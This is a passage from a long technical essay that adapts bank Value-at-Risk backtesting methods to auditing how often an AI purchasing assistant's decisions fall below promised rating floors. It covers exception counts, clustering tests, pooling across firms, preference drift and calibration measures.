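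The chance that a rejected model is bad also depends on how common bad models are. Suppose 100 firms use purchasing assistants, of which 90 have accurate models and ten have models with a true exception rate of 3%. Rejecting models with five or more exceptions would reject about ten accurate models and nine bad ones, so a rejected model would more likely than not be accurate. Raising the threshold to seven would reject about one accurate model and six bad ones, and the other four bad models would pass.

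The better cut-off depends on what happens after a rejection. If the owner only spends an afternoon reviewing the exceptions, false alarms do little harm and a cut-off of five is sensible. If the assistant loses its authority to buy anything, the firm may prefer seven. Over 5,000 purchases, an exception rate of 2% instead of 1% puts about 50 more purchases below their floors.

These error rates also assume that the owner never misjudges a purchase. With the 2% rate of false marks used earlier, a perfect model has an apparent exception rate of 2.98% and would show seven or more exceptions in about 62% of years.

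Campbell gives eight exceptions in 255 days as a common threshold, says that it rejects 5% of accurate models, and cites Kupiec for a 65% chance of detecting a bank that reports its 3% VaR as its 1% VaR. These figures are inconsistent, because rejecting at eight would detect that bank only 50% of the time and would reject only 0.5% of accurate models. Rejecting at seven would detect the bank 64.5% of the time and reject 1.5% of accurate models. Seven is also the lowest count above the expected number at which LR exceeds 3.84, so the "eight" is probably a slip for seven.

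Real models' errors are also less regular than a constant exception rate of 3%. Lopez (1998), in *Methods for Evaluating Value-at-Risk Estimates*, simulated returns whose volatility changed over time, then applied Kupiec's test to 250-day records from seven wrong models. Three models that ignored the changes in volatility failed the test between 21% and 52% of the time. One that tracked volatility with a slightly wrong formula failed 5.1% of the time, about as often as a correct model should. The test's failure to detect this error matters little because the model's forecasts were close to the truth.

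The test had its highest power, 81.7%, against a model that greatly overestimated how often extreme losses occur. The model set its cut-off at 3.14 standard deviations, when the correct value was 2.33. Losses that large would occur on fewer than one day in 1,000, so about four years in five would have no exceptions. The test apparently rejected the model because exceptions were so rare.

### What more audits buy

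Collecting more results is the surest way to reduce both kinds of error. This table applies Kupiec's critical value of 3.84 to larger samples and counts only rejections for too many exceptions.

| Audits | Expected exceptions | Reject at | Accurate models condemned | Chance of catching a 2% rate | Chance of catching a 3% rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 2.5 | 7 | 1.4% | 24% | 63% |
| 500 | 5 | 10 | 3.1% | 54% | 93% |
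| 1,000 | 10 | 17 | 2.6% | 78% | over 99% |

Smaller errors are much harder to detect. Lopez reports Kupiec's finding that when the true exception rate differs from the stated one by only a tenth, the test's power at 250 to 500 days is generally below 10%. Testing expected shortfall also requires large samples. In simulations for *On E-Backtesting* (2026), a test needed about 1,000 to 5,500 observations for a 70–90% chance of detecting forecasts that understated expected shortfall by a tenth, even when expected shortfall covered the worst 5% of days instead of the worst 1%.

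A bank gets one result per trading day with little extra effort, but that gives it only about 250 a year, and waiting for a second year of results would let a bad model run longer. An AI may make thousands of decisions a week, but each audit takes up the principal's time. At three minutes each, 1,000 audits would take the design firm's owner 50 hours. Only audited decisions count toward the test, so a random sample of 250 gives about as much information on five million purchases as on 5,000.

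The arithmetic is worst for very rare failures. If n audits produce no exceptions, the highest exception rate still consistent with that record at 95% confidence is the p that solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For 250 clean audits, p is about 1.2%. A year of clean audits therefore can't establish that the exception rate is at most the promised 1%, which would take 299 clean audits. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, a reasonable demand if a failure means paying a fraudulent invoice, the firm would need about 30,000 clean audits, or 1,500 hours of reviewing. The assistant makes 5,000 purchases a year, so the firm would need six years even if it audited every one. A single exception would raise the requirement to about 47,000 audits. For failures this rare, the firm would do better to rely on spending limits and refunds than on audits.

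The firm can make its promise easier to test by having the assistant record a floor that ratings should fall below 5% of the time instead of 1%. A perfect model would average 12.5 exceptions in 250 audits, and Kupiec's test would reject a model with 20 or more. If the true rate were double the promised one, the test would detect it about 88% of the time, compared with 24% at the 1% level. But most exceptions to this higher floor would be mild disappointments, and a model could predict these well while misjudging the worst purchases. The Basel Committee faced the same choice and kept the 99% level because it wanted the test to match the figure that sets a bank's capital, though it acknowledged the argument that such an extreme point is harder to estimate. It also allowed banks to run further tests at other levels and present the results as supporting evidence.

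### Too few exceptions

Kupiec's test is two-sided because a forecast can also be too cautious. Campbell writes that too few exceptions suggest an overly conservative VaR. The German-language *Eine empirische Analyse der Skalierung von Value-at-Risk Schaetzungen* (2022) adds that such estimates lead to inefficient capital allocation. Many banks have nevertheless overstated their VaR.

An overly cautious assistant asks unnecessary questions. Suppose the owner lets the assistant buy without asking whenever its floor is at least 50. If its floors are all 15 points too low, it will ask about every purchase whose correct floor lies between 50 and 65. The audit would show almost no exceptions, even though the owner would have to approve minor purchases such as staplers.

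One clean year is only weak evidence of this. A perfect floor has an 8.1% chance of producing no exceptions in 250 audits, but Kupiec's test rejects the floor after such a year, with an LR of 5.03 under the usual convention that zero times the logarithm of zero is zero. Campbell says that the statistic is undefined at zero exceptions because it contains the logarithm of zero, and suggests a test such as z, which is defined there and does not reject. Two clean years would be much stronger evidence, because a perfect floor has only a 0.7% chance of producing no exceptions in 500 audits.

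With an approval threshold, the purchases that the assistant asked about give better evidence of excessive caution. If it asked 1,000 times because it put the chance of approval below 99%, and the owner approved 995 of those purchases, it could have made most of them without asking. The firm already has these answers, so checking them takes no extra reviewing time. It should count them separately from the audit results, which cover a different set of purchases.

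### Errors from fitting the model

Kupiec's test assumes that the model's parameters are known exactly. In practice, banks estimate them from limited past data. If the estimate makes VaR slightly too low, it does so on every day of the test, which raises the exception count. Exception counts will therefore vary more across banks with equally sound methods than the binomial distribution predicts.

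Escanciano and Olmo (2007), in *Backtesting Parametric Value-at-Risk with Estimation Risk*, worked out the size of this effect. When a bank fits its model only once, the variance of the test statistic rises from p(1 − p) by a term proportional to P/R, where P is the number of forecasts tested and R is the number of observations used for fitting. The extra term disappears when R is very large compared with P. In simulations with R = 250 and P = 500, ignoring it raised the false-alarm rate by up to nine percentage points, so a test meant to reject 5% of sound models could reject about 14%. If the bank refits the model as new data arrive, the extra variance can be larger, smaller or absent.

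Escanciano and Olmo's correction can change whether a model is rejected. They fitted a standard volatility model to 250 days of the S&P 500 share index and tested its 5% VaR on the next 250. One test period had four exceptions, when 12.5 would be expected. The uncorrected statistic of −2.47 was low enough to reject the model as too cautious, but the corrected statistic of −1.73 was not. They also found that the normal approximation behind both statistics works poorly at the 1% level, whether or not the settings are known, so their formula is least reliable at the level bank supervisors would need.

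Suppose the purchasing assistant buys one kind of item and sets its floor at the third-lowest of 250 past ratings, a reasonable estimate of the 1st percentile. If nothing about the owner changes and no ratings are tied, seven or more of the next 250 ratings will fall below that floor about 9% of the time, compared with 1.4% for a floor set at the true 1st percentile.

Correcting for chance error in the fitting helps the firm judge whether its method for setting floors is sound. But the owner uses one particular set of floors, and if chance error made them too high, purchases really do fall below them more than 1% of the time. The uncorrected count is therefore the relevant one for deciding how far to trust the assistant as it stands. The correction becomes useful afterwards, when the firm has to choose between refitting the same model on more ratings and replacing it.

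### Pooling principals

A company that supplies the same assistant to 100 firms could combine their audits. With 250 results from each firm, it would have 25,000 results and expect 250 exceptions at a 1% rate. The combined audit would detect a rise in the average rate from 1% to 1.2% about 86% of the time, far more often than any single firm's audit could.

However, a correct average can hide errors in the individual series. Chen and Zhou (2026), in *High Dimensional Mean Test for Shrinking Random Variables with Applications to Backtesting*, simulated 100 series of forecasts, of which 20 had an exception rate of 2.5%, 60 had 0.5% and 20 had the correct 1%. The average was 1%, and a test of the pooled total had little power to detect that 80 of the 100 forecasts were wrong.

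A pooled test is even more likely to miss a single badly served owner. If 99 owners have an exception rate of 1% and one has a rate of 10%, the expected total over 250 audits each is 272.5, compared with 250 if all 100 had a rate of 1%. The standard deviation is about 16, so the pooled test would pass roughly 70% of the time. Yet the badly served owner would have about 25 exceptions, which no accurate model would plausibly produce.

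The supplier could test each owner separately, but the chance of a false alarm grows with the number of tests. If it rejects models with seven or more exceptions and all 100 models are accurate, at least one will fail with a probability of 75%. To bring this below 5%, the supplier would have to reject only at ten or more. According to the Basel Committee's figures, a model with a true rate of 3% passes that test 77.9% of the time. The supplier would therefore catch the owner with a 10% rate but miss most of those with 3%.

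Chen and Zhou's compromise is to average the exceptions within many overlapping groups and base the test on the group that deviates most from the promised rate. If the groups are suitably chosen, all the group averages can be correct only if every individual rate is correct. They randomly reweight the data to estimate how large the biggest deviation would be by chance. In their simulations, the test detected errors that the pooled test missed, although errors cancelled out again when the groups were very large. The method allows some dependence between series but assumes that most are only weakly related. Assistants built on the same underlying model may violate that assumption, because one faulty update could produce exceptions for every owner in the same week.

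Averages can mislead within a single firm too. Suppose 200 of the owner's 250 audited purchases are routine supplies with an exception rate of 0.5%, and 50 are furniture with a rate of 3%. The expected total is 2.5 exceptions, the same as for a perfect model, although the assistant is too cautious about supplies and poor at choosing furniture. For a related reason, the Basel Committee recommended separate backtests for parts of a bank's trading business, so that the bank can trace a problem to the unit that caused it. With only 50 furniture audits a year, the firm would learn slowly. It should also fix the categories in advance, because anyone who searches through enough of them afterward will find one that looks bad by chance.

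## Testing whether exceptions cluster

Case B passed Kupiec's test with four exceptions in 250 audited purchases. But all four fell on consecutive audited decisions, which would almost never happen if the model were accurate. Detecting this clustering requires a test of the order in which exceptions occur.

A model can be bad even when its average exception rate is correct. Suppose an assistant's exception rate is 0.5% for eleven months of the year and 6.5% in the other month. The yearly rate is exactly the promised 1%. But in the bad month, about 27 of its 417 purchases would fall below their floors, when the owner had reason to expect four.

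Campbell describes an extreme case in which a bank's exceptions always come in pairs. On the day after the first of a pair, the chance of another is 100%, so the figure the bank reports that day is not a 1% VaR. Campbell adds that a bank may find it harder to recover from a string of large losses than from a greater number spread over the year. For a design firm, a run of disappointing chairs suggests that the assistant carried on unchanged after the first bad rating, though it won't bankrupt the firm.

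### The Markov test

Christoffersen (1998), in *Evaluating interval forecasts*, criticised earlier work for checking only the average rate, and proposed a stricter standard. Whatever has happened so far, the chance that the next outcome is an exception should still be the promised rate p:

P(I(t) = 1 | I(t−1), I(t−2), …) = p

Conditional coverage requires both unconditional coverage (the right average rate of exceptions) and independence, meaning that past exceptions don't help predict the next one.

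Christoffersen's Markov test covers the simplest way for independence to fail, in which the chance of an exception depends on whether the previous outcome was one. The firm sorts every pair of successive audited decisions into a two-by-two table. In Case B, the 250 decisions make 249 pairs:

| | Next is a pass | Next is an exception | Share followed by an exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a pass | 244 | 1 | 0.4% |
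| After an exception | 1 | 3 | 75% |

If exceptions were independent, the two percentages should be about equal. Write π01 for the chance of an exception after a pass, π11 for the chance of an exception after an exception, and n01 for the number of passes followed by an exception, with n00, n10 and n11 defined in the same way. Following the formulas in Christoffersen and Pelletier (2003), in *Backtesting Value-at-Risk*, the logarithm of the probability of the record is

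ln L(π01, π11) = n00 ln(1 − π01) + n01 ln π01 + n10 ln(1 − π11) + n11 ln π11

With the observed rates of 1/245 and 3/4, this comes to −8.75. If one rate applied after passes and exceptions alike, the best-fitting rate would be 4/249 and the logarithm would be −20.49. The test statistic is twice the difference:

LR(independence) = 2 × (−8.75 + 20.49) ≈ 23.5

As with Kupiec's test, a value above 3.84 rejects the model at the 5% level. Four exceptions would leave a bank in the green zone, where its capital requirement does not rise, but the evidence against this model is overwhelming. An exact calculation also shows that four exceptions placed at random among 250 decisions would all be consecutive about once in 640,000 tries.

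When exceptions cluster less strongly, the result can depend on a single pair of ratings. If only two of the four exceptions had been adjacent, the statistic would have been 4.1, just enough to reject. One careless rating next to a real exception could therefore make the test reject a good model.

Conditional coverage has its own joint test, which compares the same two observed rates with the promised 1%:

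LR(joint) = 2 × [ln L(π01, π11) − ln L(0.01, 0.01)]

The joint test rejects only when its statistic exceeds 5.99, because it restricts two numbers instead of one. The table gives all three statistics for Case A (assuming its first and last decisions were passes), for Case B, and for a variant of Case B in which the exceptions fall on decisions 101, 103, 105 and 107.

| Record | Kupiec (rejects above 3.84) | Markov independence (above 3.84) | Joint (above 5.99) |
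|---|---|---|---|
| Case A: seven, scattered | 5.50, rejects | 0.41 | 5.94 |
| Case B: four in a row | 0.77 | 23.5, rejects | 24.3, rejects |
| Variant: four, alternating with passes | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.91 |

Case A fails Kupiec's test but narrowly passes the joint test, since its exceptions are too frequent but do not cluster. Campbell reports a simulation of the reverse problem, in which a 5% VaR had the right average exception rate but its exceptions clustered. An exception followed 20% of exceptions but only 4.2% of non-exceptions. Over a year, the independence test detected the fault 56% of the time and the joint test 50%. Campbell recommends a single-purpose test when there is reason to expect one kind of fault. A firm that worries about both kinds could run both single-purpose tests, but the second test would add another chance of a false alarm.

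The cut-offs are unreliable for so few exceptions. In simulations in *Testing interval forecasts* (Dumitrescu, Hurlin and Madkour, 2011), with a 1% exception rate and 250 results, the joint test rejected only about 1% of accurate models when it should have rejected 5%. Earlier studies had found that it rejected too many accurate models. Dumitrescu and colleagues attribute the difference to whether the calculation includes the first observation.

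Christoffersen and Pelletier avoid the problem by simulation. They generate 9,999 random records with the promised exception rate, calculate the statistic for each, and count how many of the results are at least as high as the statistic for the real record. A firm could do this on a laptop in seconds.

### Exceptions that are close but not adjacent

The variant of Case B is almost as suspicious as the original, but its Markov statistic is only 0.13 because the test compares each decision only with the one before, and no two of these exceptions are adjacent. Campbell notes that the test would also miss a bank whose losses depend on what happened a week ago. Clements and Taylor (2003), in *Evaluating interval forecasts of high-frequency financial data*, found the Markov approach unsuitable for share-index futures whose volatility follows a regular pattern, and used a regression instead. An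 assistant that misjudges purchases at every quarter-end, when budgets close, would have a similarly regular pattern of exceptions.

Duration tests use the waits between exceptions. If exceptions are independent and occur 1% of the time, the average wait is 100 decisions, and having already waited 80 makes no difference to the chance that the next decision is an exception. Christoffersen and Pelletier allow that chance to change with the length of the wait, D, by fitting a Weibull distribution:

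chance of an exception after a wait of D ≈ aᵇ × b × Dᵇ⁻¹

The chance is constant when b is 1. When b is below 1, it is highest just after an exception and then falls, which produces more short and long waits than a constant chance would. The test compares the best-fitting b with 1. In the variant of Case B, the waits are 2, 2 and 2, with incomplete waits of at least 101 and 143 at the two ends. The best-fitting b is about 0.33 and the statistic is about 8.1, well above 3.84.

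To measure power, Christoffersen and Pelletier simulated share returns with changing volatility and a bank that used historical simulation, which sets VaR from the worst of the last 250 days' results. This method reacts slowly when markets become turbulent. An assistant that set its floors from the owner's last 250 ratings would also react slowly when those ratings became more variable.

| Promised exception rate | Days tested | Markov test detects | Duration test detects |
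|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 28.3% | 46.6% |
| 5% | 1,500 | 60.2% | 87.7% |
| 1% | 500 | 24.6% | 25.6% |
| 1% | 1,500 | 32.0% | 53.6% |

Campbell quotes the first row as 46% against 28% to show the advantage of duration tests. At a 1% exception rate and 500 days, the advantage almost disappears because so few exceptions leave few waits between them to measure. These figures also overstate how well both tests perform, because the simulation discarded records with fewer than two exceptions. A firm that mainly wants to detect clusters would do better to record a 5% floor alongside the 1% floor.

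Dumitrescu and colleagues use a simpler test. They divide the record into blocks, preferably of about 25 results, and test whether the number of exceptions per block follows the binomial distribution. In both versions of Case B, all four exceptions fall in the block of results 101 to 125, which should contain 0.25 on average. An accurate model would put four or more exceptions in at least one of the year's ten blocks only about 0.1% of the time. With 250 results, the block test detected the slow historical-simulation model about twice as often as Christoffersen's joint test at a 5% exception rate, and about 30% more often at 1%.

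None of these methods can find a cluster that the audit skipped. If one purchase in 20 is audited, a burst of ten bad purchases produces half an exception on average. When an audit finds an exception, the owner could review the ten purchases on either side of it. Those reviews would show how many nearby purchases were also bad, but their results, like complaints, should be left out of the exception count.

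### Predicting exceptions from what was known beforehand

Past exceptions are only one kind of information that might predict the next. Engle and Manganelli (2004), in *CAViaR*, require the chance of an exception to be independent of everything known when the bank made its forecast. Their dynamic quantile test checks this with a regression. A common version uses the last four outcomes and the VaR forecast itself:

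I(t) − 0.01 = β0 + β1[I(t−1) − 0.01] + … + β4[I(t−4) − 0.01] + β5 VaR(t) + u(t)

Here u(t) is the part the regression leaves unexplained. For an accurate model, every β is zero. If β0 alone differs from zero, the average rate is wrong. Positive values of β1 to β4 mean exceptions cluster within four days of one another, and a positive β5 means exceptions are more common when the forecast is high.

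The extra information can change the result. *Continuous Hidden Markov Models for Equity Returns* (2026) tested a 1% VaR model on 572 days. Christoffersen's joint test did not reject the model (p = 0.137), but the four-lag regression did (p = 0.017). A simpler version of the model narrowly passed the regression test (p = 0.056). *Evaluating Value-at-Risk Models with Desk-Level Data* (2011) compared tests on simulated trading results modelled on real trading desks. It found that Engle and Manganelli's test performed best overall and that duration tests also did well in many cases.

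For the purchasing assistant, the firm could replace some of the past outcomes with facts about the purchase:

- the type of item and the project it was for
- whether the supplier was new
- the price
- the number of weeks since the assistant last updated its preference model.

The assistant has to log these variables before it buys. If the firm included a later event, such as whether the owner returned the item, the regression would "predict" exceptions from their consequences.

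Suppose that over two years the firm audits 500 purchases and finds five exceptions, exactly the promised 1%, so Kupiec's statistic is zero. Forty of the purchases came from new suppliers, and these include four of the five exceptions. The exception rate is 10% for new suppliers and 0.2% for the rest. A regression with only a constant and a new-supplier indicator gives β0 = −0.8 percentage points and β1 = 9.8 percentage points. The test statistic is 35.6, above the cut-off of 5.99.

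Under the usual chi-squared approximation, an accurate model would produce a statistic that high about once in 50 million tries. An exact calculation gives about once in 9,000. The conclusion still holds, but a less extreme result that looked strong under the approximation might not hold under an exact calculation. *Measurement of Common Risk Factors* (2017) therefore uses simulated cut-offs, along with a logistic regression, which keeps every predicted probability between 0 and 1.

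Five exceptions can support only one or two predictors, which the firm should choose in advance.

### What a cluster suggests about the model

When exceptions cluster by supplier, topic or type of task, the most likely explanation is that the preference model is missing a feature. For example, the owner may distrust suppliers without a returns policy, while the model has no input for returns policies. *Spectral backtests of forecast distributions with application to risk management* (2017) makes the equivalent point about banks, that tests of conditional coverage should be better at detecting a failure to use all the available information. Refitting the same model on more ratings won't help if its inputs leave out the relevant fact.

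Clusters in time suggest that the owner's preferences have changed or that the assistant updates too slowly, and often both. If exceptions become more common in the weeks after each update and drop after the next one, the firm should update more often. If they continue through several updates, the model is more likely to be missing a feature. A cluster in time may also be a cluster by topic, for example if the firm bought all its chairs in March. Including both the date and the type of item in the regression can separate these explanations, but only if the firm also bought some chairs in other months.

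One of Engle and Manganelli's forecasting models addresses slow updating by raising VaR immediately after each exception and lowering it very slightly after each day without one. The assistant could similarly lower all its floors by 9.9 points after an exception and raise them by 0.1 after a pass, so that the changes cancel out at an exception rate of 1%. This makes long runs of exceptions less likely, although the adjustment is the same whether a rating missed its floor by one point or by fifty.

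The remedy could also make a poor model look adequate, because lower floors reduce the number of exceptions without improving the assistant's understanding of what the owner wants. Dimitriadis and Puke (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions*, found a similar mismatch in 1% VaR forecasts for US share-index futures from 2008 to 2022. Historical simulation was the only one of three methods to pass a calibration test, but it had the worst average accuracy score, 5.11 against 4.02 for the best method (lower is better). The test checked only whether forecasts were right given their own level, not whether they reflected other available information, such as a developing crisis.

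### Several decisions within one task

Suppose the owner asks the assistant to furnish a second studio, and it wrongly concludes that the owner wants everything in white. It then buys 80 white items, and the audit selects four of them. The result could look exactly like Case B. The Markov test would correctly reject independence, but the four exceptions would be evidence of only one misunderstanding.

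Kupiec's test becomes unreliable when exceptions often cluster. Suppose a year's 250 audits come from 50 large projects, with five audits each, and a misunderstanding spoils either all five audits of a project or none of them. If each project has a 1% chance of being spoiled, the expected number of exceptions is still 2.5. But two spoiled projects produce ten exceptions, and at least two will be spoiled in 8.9% of years. Kupiec's test would therefore find too many exceptions that often, compared with 1.4% of years if the decisions were independent.

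A standard formula gives a rough idea of how much information remains. If each project has m audited decisions and the correlation between outcomes in the same project is ρ, then n decisions are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For 250 decisions in groups of five with a correlation of 0.5, that is about 83.

The simplest solution is to audit one randomly chosen decision per project. This gives a project of 100 purchases the same weight as a project of two, so the resulting error rate is an average across projects and may differ from the rate per purchase. Alternatively, the assistant could record a floor for the lowest rating in each project. It can't reuse the individual floors for this, because five independent purchases, each with a 1% chance of an exception, have a 4.9% chance of producing at least one.

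The firm could also keep every decision and calculate the margin of error from differences between projects. Banks face a related problem with forecasts that span several days, because two ten-day forecasts made a day apart share nine days of results. *Semiparametric Conditional Quantile Models for Financial Returns and Realized Volatility* (2013) suggests comparing each outcome only with earlier outcomes that do not overlap it, with a margin of error that allows for remaining correlation. Its authors knew of no other reliable test for such forecasts.

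Reviews can also create dependence between exceptions. If the owner rates 15 purchases in one day while in a bad mood, the low ratings may reflect that mood. The firm should log the time of each rating as well as each purchase, and spread the reviews out.

### Drift, inconsistency and considered revision

Even when a cluster does reflect a change in the owner's ratings, the right response depends on the kind of change.

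Preference drift is a gradual change that the owner may not notice. For example, as the firm wins larger clients, the owner starts to care more about how the office looks and less about price. In October the owner rates a cheap lamp 55, but would have rated it 75 in January. Exceptions become steadily more common among the affected items, so the assistant should give more weight to recent ratings.

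Ratings are inconsistent when they vary without a lasting change in preference. For example, the owner rates a box of notebooks 80 on Tuesday and 50 on Thursday, cannot say why, and might rate it 75 next week. Exceptions caused by inconsistency should be scattered over time. An assistant that treated each one as a new preference would be fitting noise, so it should average over more ratings and predict a wider range.

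In a considered revision, the owner changes their mind for a reason. For example, they learn that a courier company underpays its drivers, weigh the extra cost of switching, and decide to stop using it. Exceptions then begin abruptly, and all involve that courier. A one-sentence instruction from the owner is more useful here than more data, and can replace months of low ratings. The assistant should not average the new judgment with the old ones, because the owner has rejected the old ones.

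Four exceptions in a row can occur because the owner's preferences changed or because the owner rated carelessly one afternoon. The firm cannot always tell which from the hit sequence alone, but it can show the owner the same purchases again after a few days and then ask whether anything has changed.

### Evidence on preference drift

In *PEARL*, Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026) simulated how changing preferences affect models that predict them. They used PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people rated answers from 21 language models on a scale of 1 to 100. After training the models on half of each person's data, they reversed the ratings of a quarter, half or three quarters of the people, so a 90 on the full scale would become an 11. Some models then kept learning from new ratings, while one stayed fixed.

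Calibration error is the average gap between predicted and actual ratings, measured here after converting the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. The fixed model had an error of 0.37 with half of the people reversed and 0.42 with three quarters reversed. It still predicted ratings of 0.9 to 1.0 for answers whose actual ratings averaged about 0.55. Models that kept learning had errors below 0.03.

Those low errors come from the end of the experiment, after the models had gone through the data ten times. After a single pass with half the people reversed, the answers PEARL chose earned an average rating of 0.544, barely above the fixed model's 0.541. By the tenth pass, PEARL had reached 0.641. An owner normally rates each purchase once, so a real assistant could take much longer to recover than one would expect from the final figures, and its exceptions would cluster in the meantime.

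The simulation is also cruder than the idea behind it. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy argue that preferences usually change in part: someone who starts to prefer longer answers still wants them to be accurate. PEARL therefore reduces its confidence only in the kinds of prediction that have turned out wrong. But the PRISM experiment simulated change by reversing all the ratings of some people in the group, and few real owners' preferences will change so completely.

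PEARL also tracks each person's recent errors, giving the latest one a weight of 70%. This lets it react to a real change after one interaction, but a single careless rating would have the same initial effect. The method's success with reversed ratings is therefore weak evidence that it can distinguish drift from inconsistency.

Studies that retest real people have covered much shorter periods than a year. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* retested people after three days, and the kidney-allocation study by Keswani and colleagues did so within two weeks, so most of the changed answers probably reflect inconsistency rather than drift. In two weeks, the design firm would collect about ten audited ratings. To measure drift over a year, it would have to repeat some ratings after several months.

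## Severity, calibration and continuous monitoring

A hit sequence does not record severity. If the floor for a toner cartridge is 62, ratings of 60 and 5 each count as one exception. The sequence also does not measure how well the model predicted the ratings above the floor, which are about 99% of the owner's ratings.

### Expected shortfall

Banks measure severity with expected shortfall (ES), the average loss on days when the loss goes beyond VaR. For the worst 2.5% of days, it is the average of the VaR figures at every level from 0% to 2.5%:

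ES(2.5%) = (1/0.025) × ∫ VaR(u) du, for u from 0 to 0.025

The Basel rules use 2.5% expected shortfall because it roughly equals 1% VaR when results follow a normal distribution, as Nolde and Ziegel (2016) explain in *Elicitability and backtesting*. For a bank whose daily results have a standard deviation of $4.3 million, both measures are about $10 million. If the bank starts selling insurance against a market crash, which gives it a 0.5% chance each day of losing $300 million, its 1% VaR rises only to about $11 million, because a loss that rare lies beyond the cut-off. Its expected shortfall rises to about $68 million.

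A bank that set its capital by VaR could therefore take on the risk of rare, very large losses while holding almost no extra capital. *E-backtesting* (Wang, Wang and Ziegel, 2025) quotes the Basel Committee's explanation that expected shortfall would capture this "tail risk" more prudently.

Supervisors still approve models by counting VaR exceptions. One practical reason is that the capital figure doesn't correspond to any single day's result. The Basel Committee requires banks to calculate expected shortfall for price shocks lasting at least ten days, as if the worst 12 months since at least 2007 were happening again. Another reason is that counting exceptions requires very few assumptions about the losses.

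Banks also model the risk that borrowers default, using a one-year VaR that losses should exceed with a probability of 0.1%, or once in a thousand years. The Committee accepts that standard backtesting cannot validate a model of such rare losses, so its rules rely more on stress tests and sensitivity analyses. The design firm could similarly send its assistant a fake invoice now and then, instead of waiting for a fraudster to send one.

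### The dispute over elicitability

The statistician Tilmann Gneiting pointed out in 2011 that expected shortfall is not elicitable, and some people concluded that nobody could backtest it. A quantity is elicitable if there is a scoring rule under which a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the true value. VaR has such a rule. For a 1% VaR forecast of V, one version is

score = 0.01 × V + max(loss − V, 0)

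where lower is better. Raising V by $1 million costs $10,000 every day and saves up to $1 million on days when the loss exceeds V. The two effects balance when losses exceed V on exactly 1% of days.

A small example shows why expected shortfall has no such rule. For simplicity, suppose expected shortfall is the average of the worst half of outcomes. Portfolio A always loses $1 million. Portfolio B loses nothing 75% of the time and $2 million otherwise, so its worst half also averages $1 million. If a rule rewarded honest forecasts, "$1 million" would get the best expected score for each portfolio. It would then also get the best expected score for a coin toss between them, because a forecast's expected score for the coin toss is the average of its expected scores for the two portfolios. But the worst half of the coin toss's outcomes averages $1.25 million, so the rule would reward the wrong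 forecast.

This prevents anyone from ranking two forecasters on their expected shortfall figures alone. Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting (2015) show in *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk* that a rule can score expected shortfall and value at risk together, so forecasters who report both can be ranked. The problem also doesn't rule out an ordinary backtest, which only checks whether one set of forecasts is correct. Acerbi and Szekely made this point in 2014, and *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) repeats it.

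One such test, which McNeil and Frey published in 2000, uses only the exception days. It takes the difference between each loss and the forecast expected shortfall, divides it by that day's forecast volatility, and checks whether the average is zero. The assistant could record a similar forecast. Suppose it uses 5% floors and predicts that ratings below the floor will average 8 points below it. After 250 audits it has 12 exceptions, close to the expected 12.5, but they average 23 points below the floor. The model would pass a test that only counts exceptions, but might fail a severity test. But with only 12 exceptions, two or three terrible purchases could account for the whole difference.

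### Using the whole forecast

A model that forecasts a full range of outcomes gives the firm something to check at every audit. Write F(t) for the model's forecast distribution, so that F(t) evaluated at a rating is the forecast probability of that rating or a lower one. The probability integral transform is this function evaluated at the actual rating:

P(t) = F(t)(R(t))

If the owner gives a chair 70 and the model put a 30% chance on 70 or less, P is 0.30. For a perfect model, these values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and past values carry no information about the next. A 1% exception is simply a value below 0.01. (Star ratings are too coarse for this unless the firm breaks ties at random.)

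US banks have reported this figure for every trading day since 2013, according to Gordy and McNeil's *Spectral backtests of forecast distributions with application to risk management*. Supervisors can therefore work out the exceptions at any level, not just 1%.

Berkowitz's 2001 test converts each P into the matching point on a standard normal curve, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.01 becomes −2.33. It then fits a normal distribution to the results and tests whether the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. A mean below 0 would show that the assistant's predicted ratings are too high on average, and a standard deviation above 1 would show that its predicted distributions are too narrow. The test can also be limited to the bad tail.

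The extra information makes small errors easier to detect. Suppose ratings follow a normal distribution whose standard deviation is 10% larger than the model predicts. The exception rate rises from 1% to 1.7%, and a test that rejects the model at seven or more exceptions in 250 audits would detect the error 14% of the time. A simple test of whether the converted values have a standard deviation of 1 would detect it about 59% of the time.

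Part of that power may come from detecting errors the owner doesn't care about. An assistant that cannot tell a purchase the owner will like from one they will love would fail a test of the whole distribution, though it might never buy anything bad. Gordy and McNeil let the supervisor decide which errors matter by weighting each probability level. The ordinary exception count puts all the weight on one level, while other choices spread it over a range.

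For example, the firm could give a purchase one point if its rating is in the lowest 5% of the forecast, two if it is in the lowest 2.5% and three if it is in the lowest 1%. A perfect model would average 21.25 points in 250 audits, with a standard deviation of about 6.5. Suppose a year has five purchases worth three points, seven worth two and ten worth one. The five exceptions at the 1% level would pass Kupiec's test, but the total of 39 points is 2.7 standard deviations too high. The firm would have to set the points beforehand. When Gordy and McNeil tested the models of ten bank trading portfolios, the choice of weights materially changed the results for some portfolios.

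### Calibration of preference models

AI researchers more often check probabilities with a reliability diagram. They group predictions by the stated probability and plot how often each group came true. Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average gap between stated and observed frequencies, weighted by the size of each group:

ECE = Σ (group size / total) × |observed frequency − average stated probability|

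Suppose the assistant gave 200 purchases a 99% chance of approval and the owner approved 98% of them. It gave another 50 an 80% chance and the owner approved 70%. The ECE is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.10, or 0.028.

Testing at the approval threshold covers only the top group in this diagram, the purchases that the assistant made without asking. ECE covers all the groups, but it is a poor guide to the top one. If a model's confidence there is 99.9% and its accuracy is 98.9%, the calibration error is only 0.01, but failures are eleven times as common as predicted.

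A low ECE can also belong to a useless model. One that gives every purchase the overall approval rate is perfectly calibrated but can't tell a good purchase from a bad one. Dimitriadis and Puke separate the two qualities by splitting a forecaster's average score into three parts:

score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Discrimination measures how well the forecasts distinguish high outcomes from low ones, and uncertainty is the same for every forecaster. In their comparison of VaR forecasts, historical simulation passed the calibration test but had the worst overall score, because its weak discrimination outweighed its low miscalibration. Its miscalibration was the lowest of the three methods, at 0.08 compared with 0.27 for the best-scoring method, but its discrimination was only 0.54 compared with that method's 1.83.

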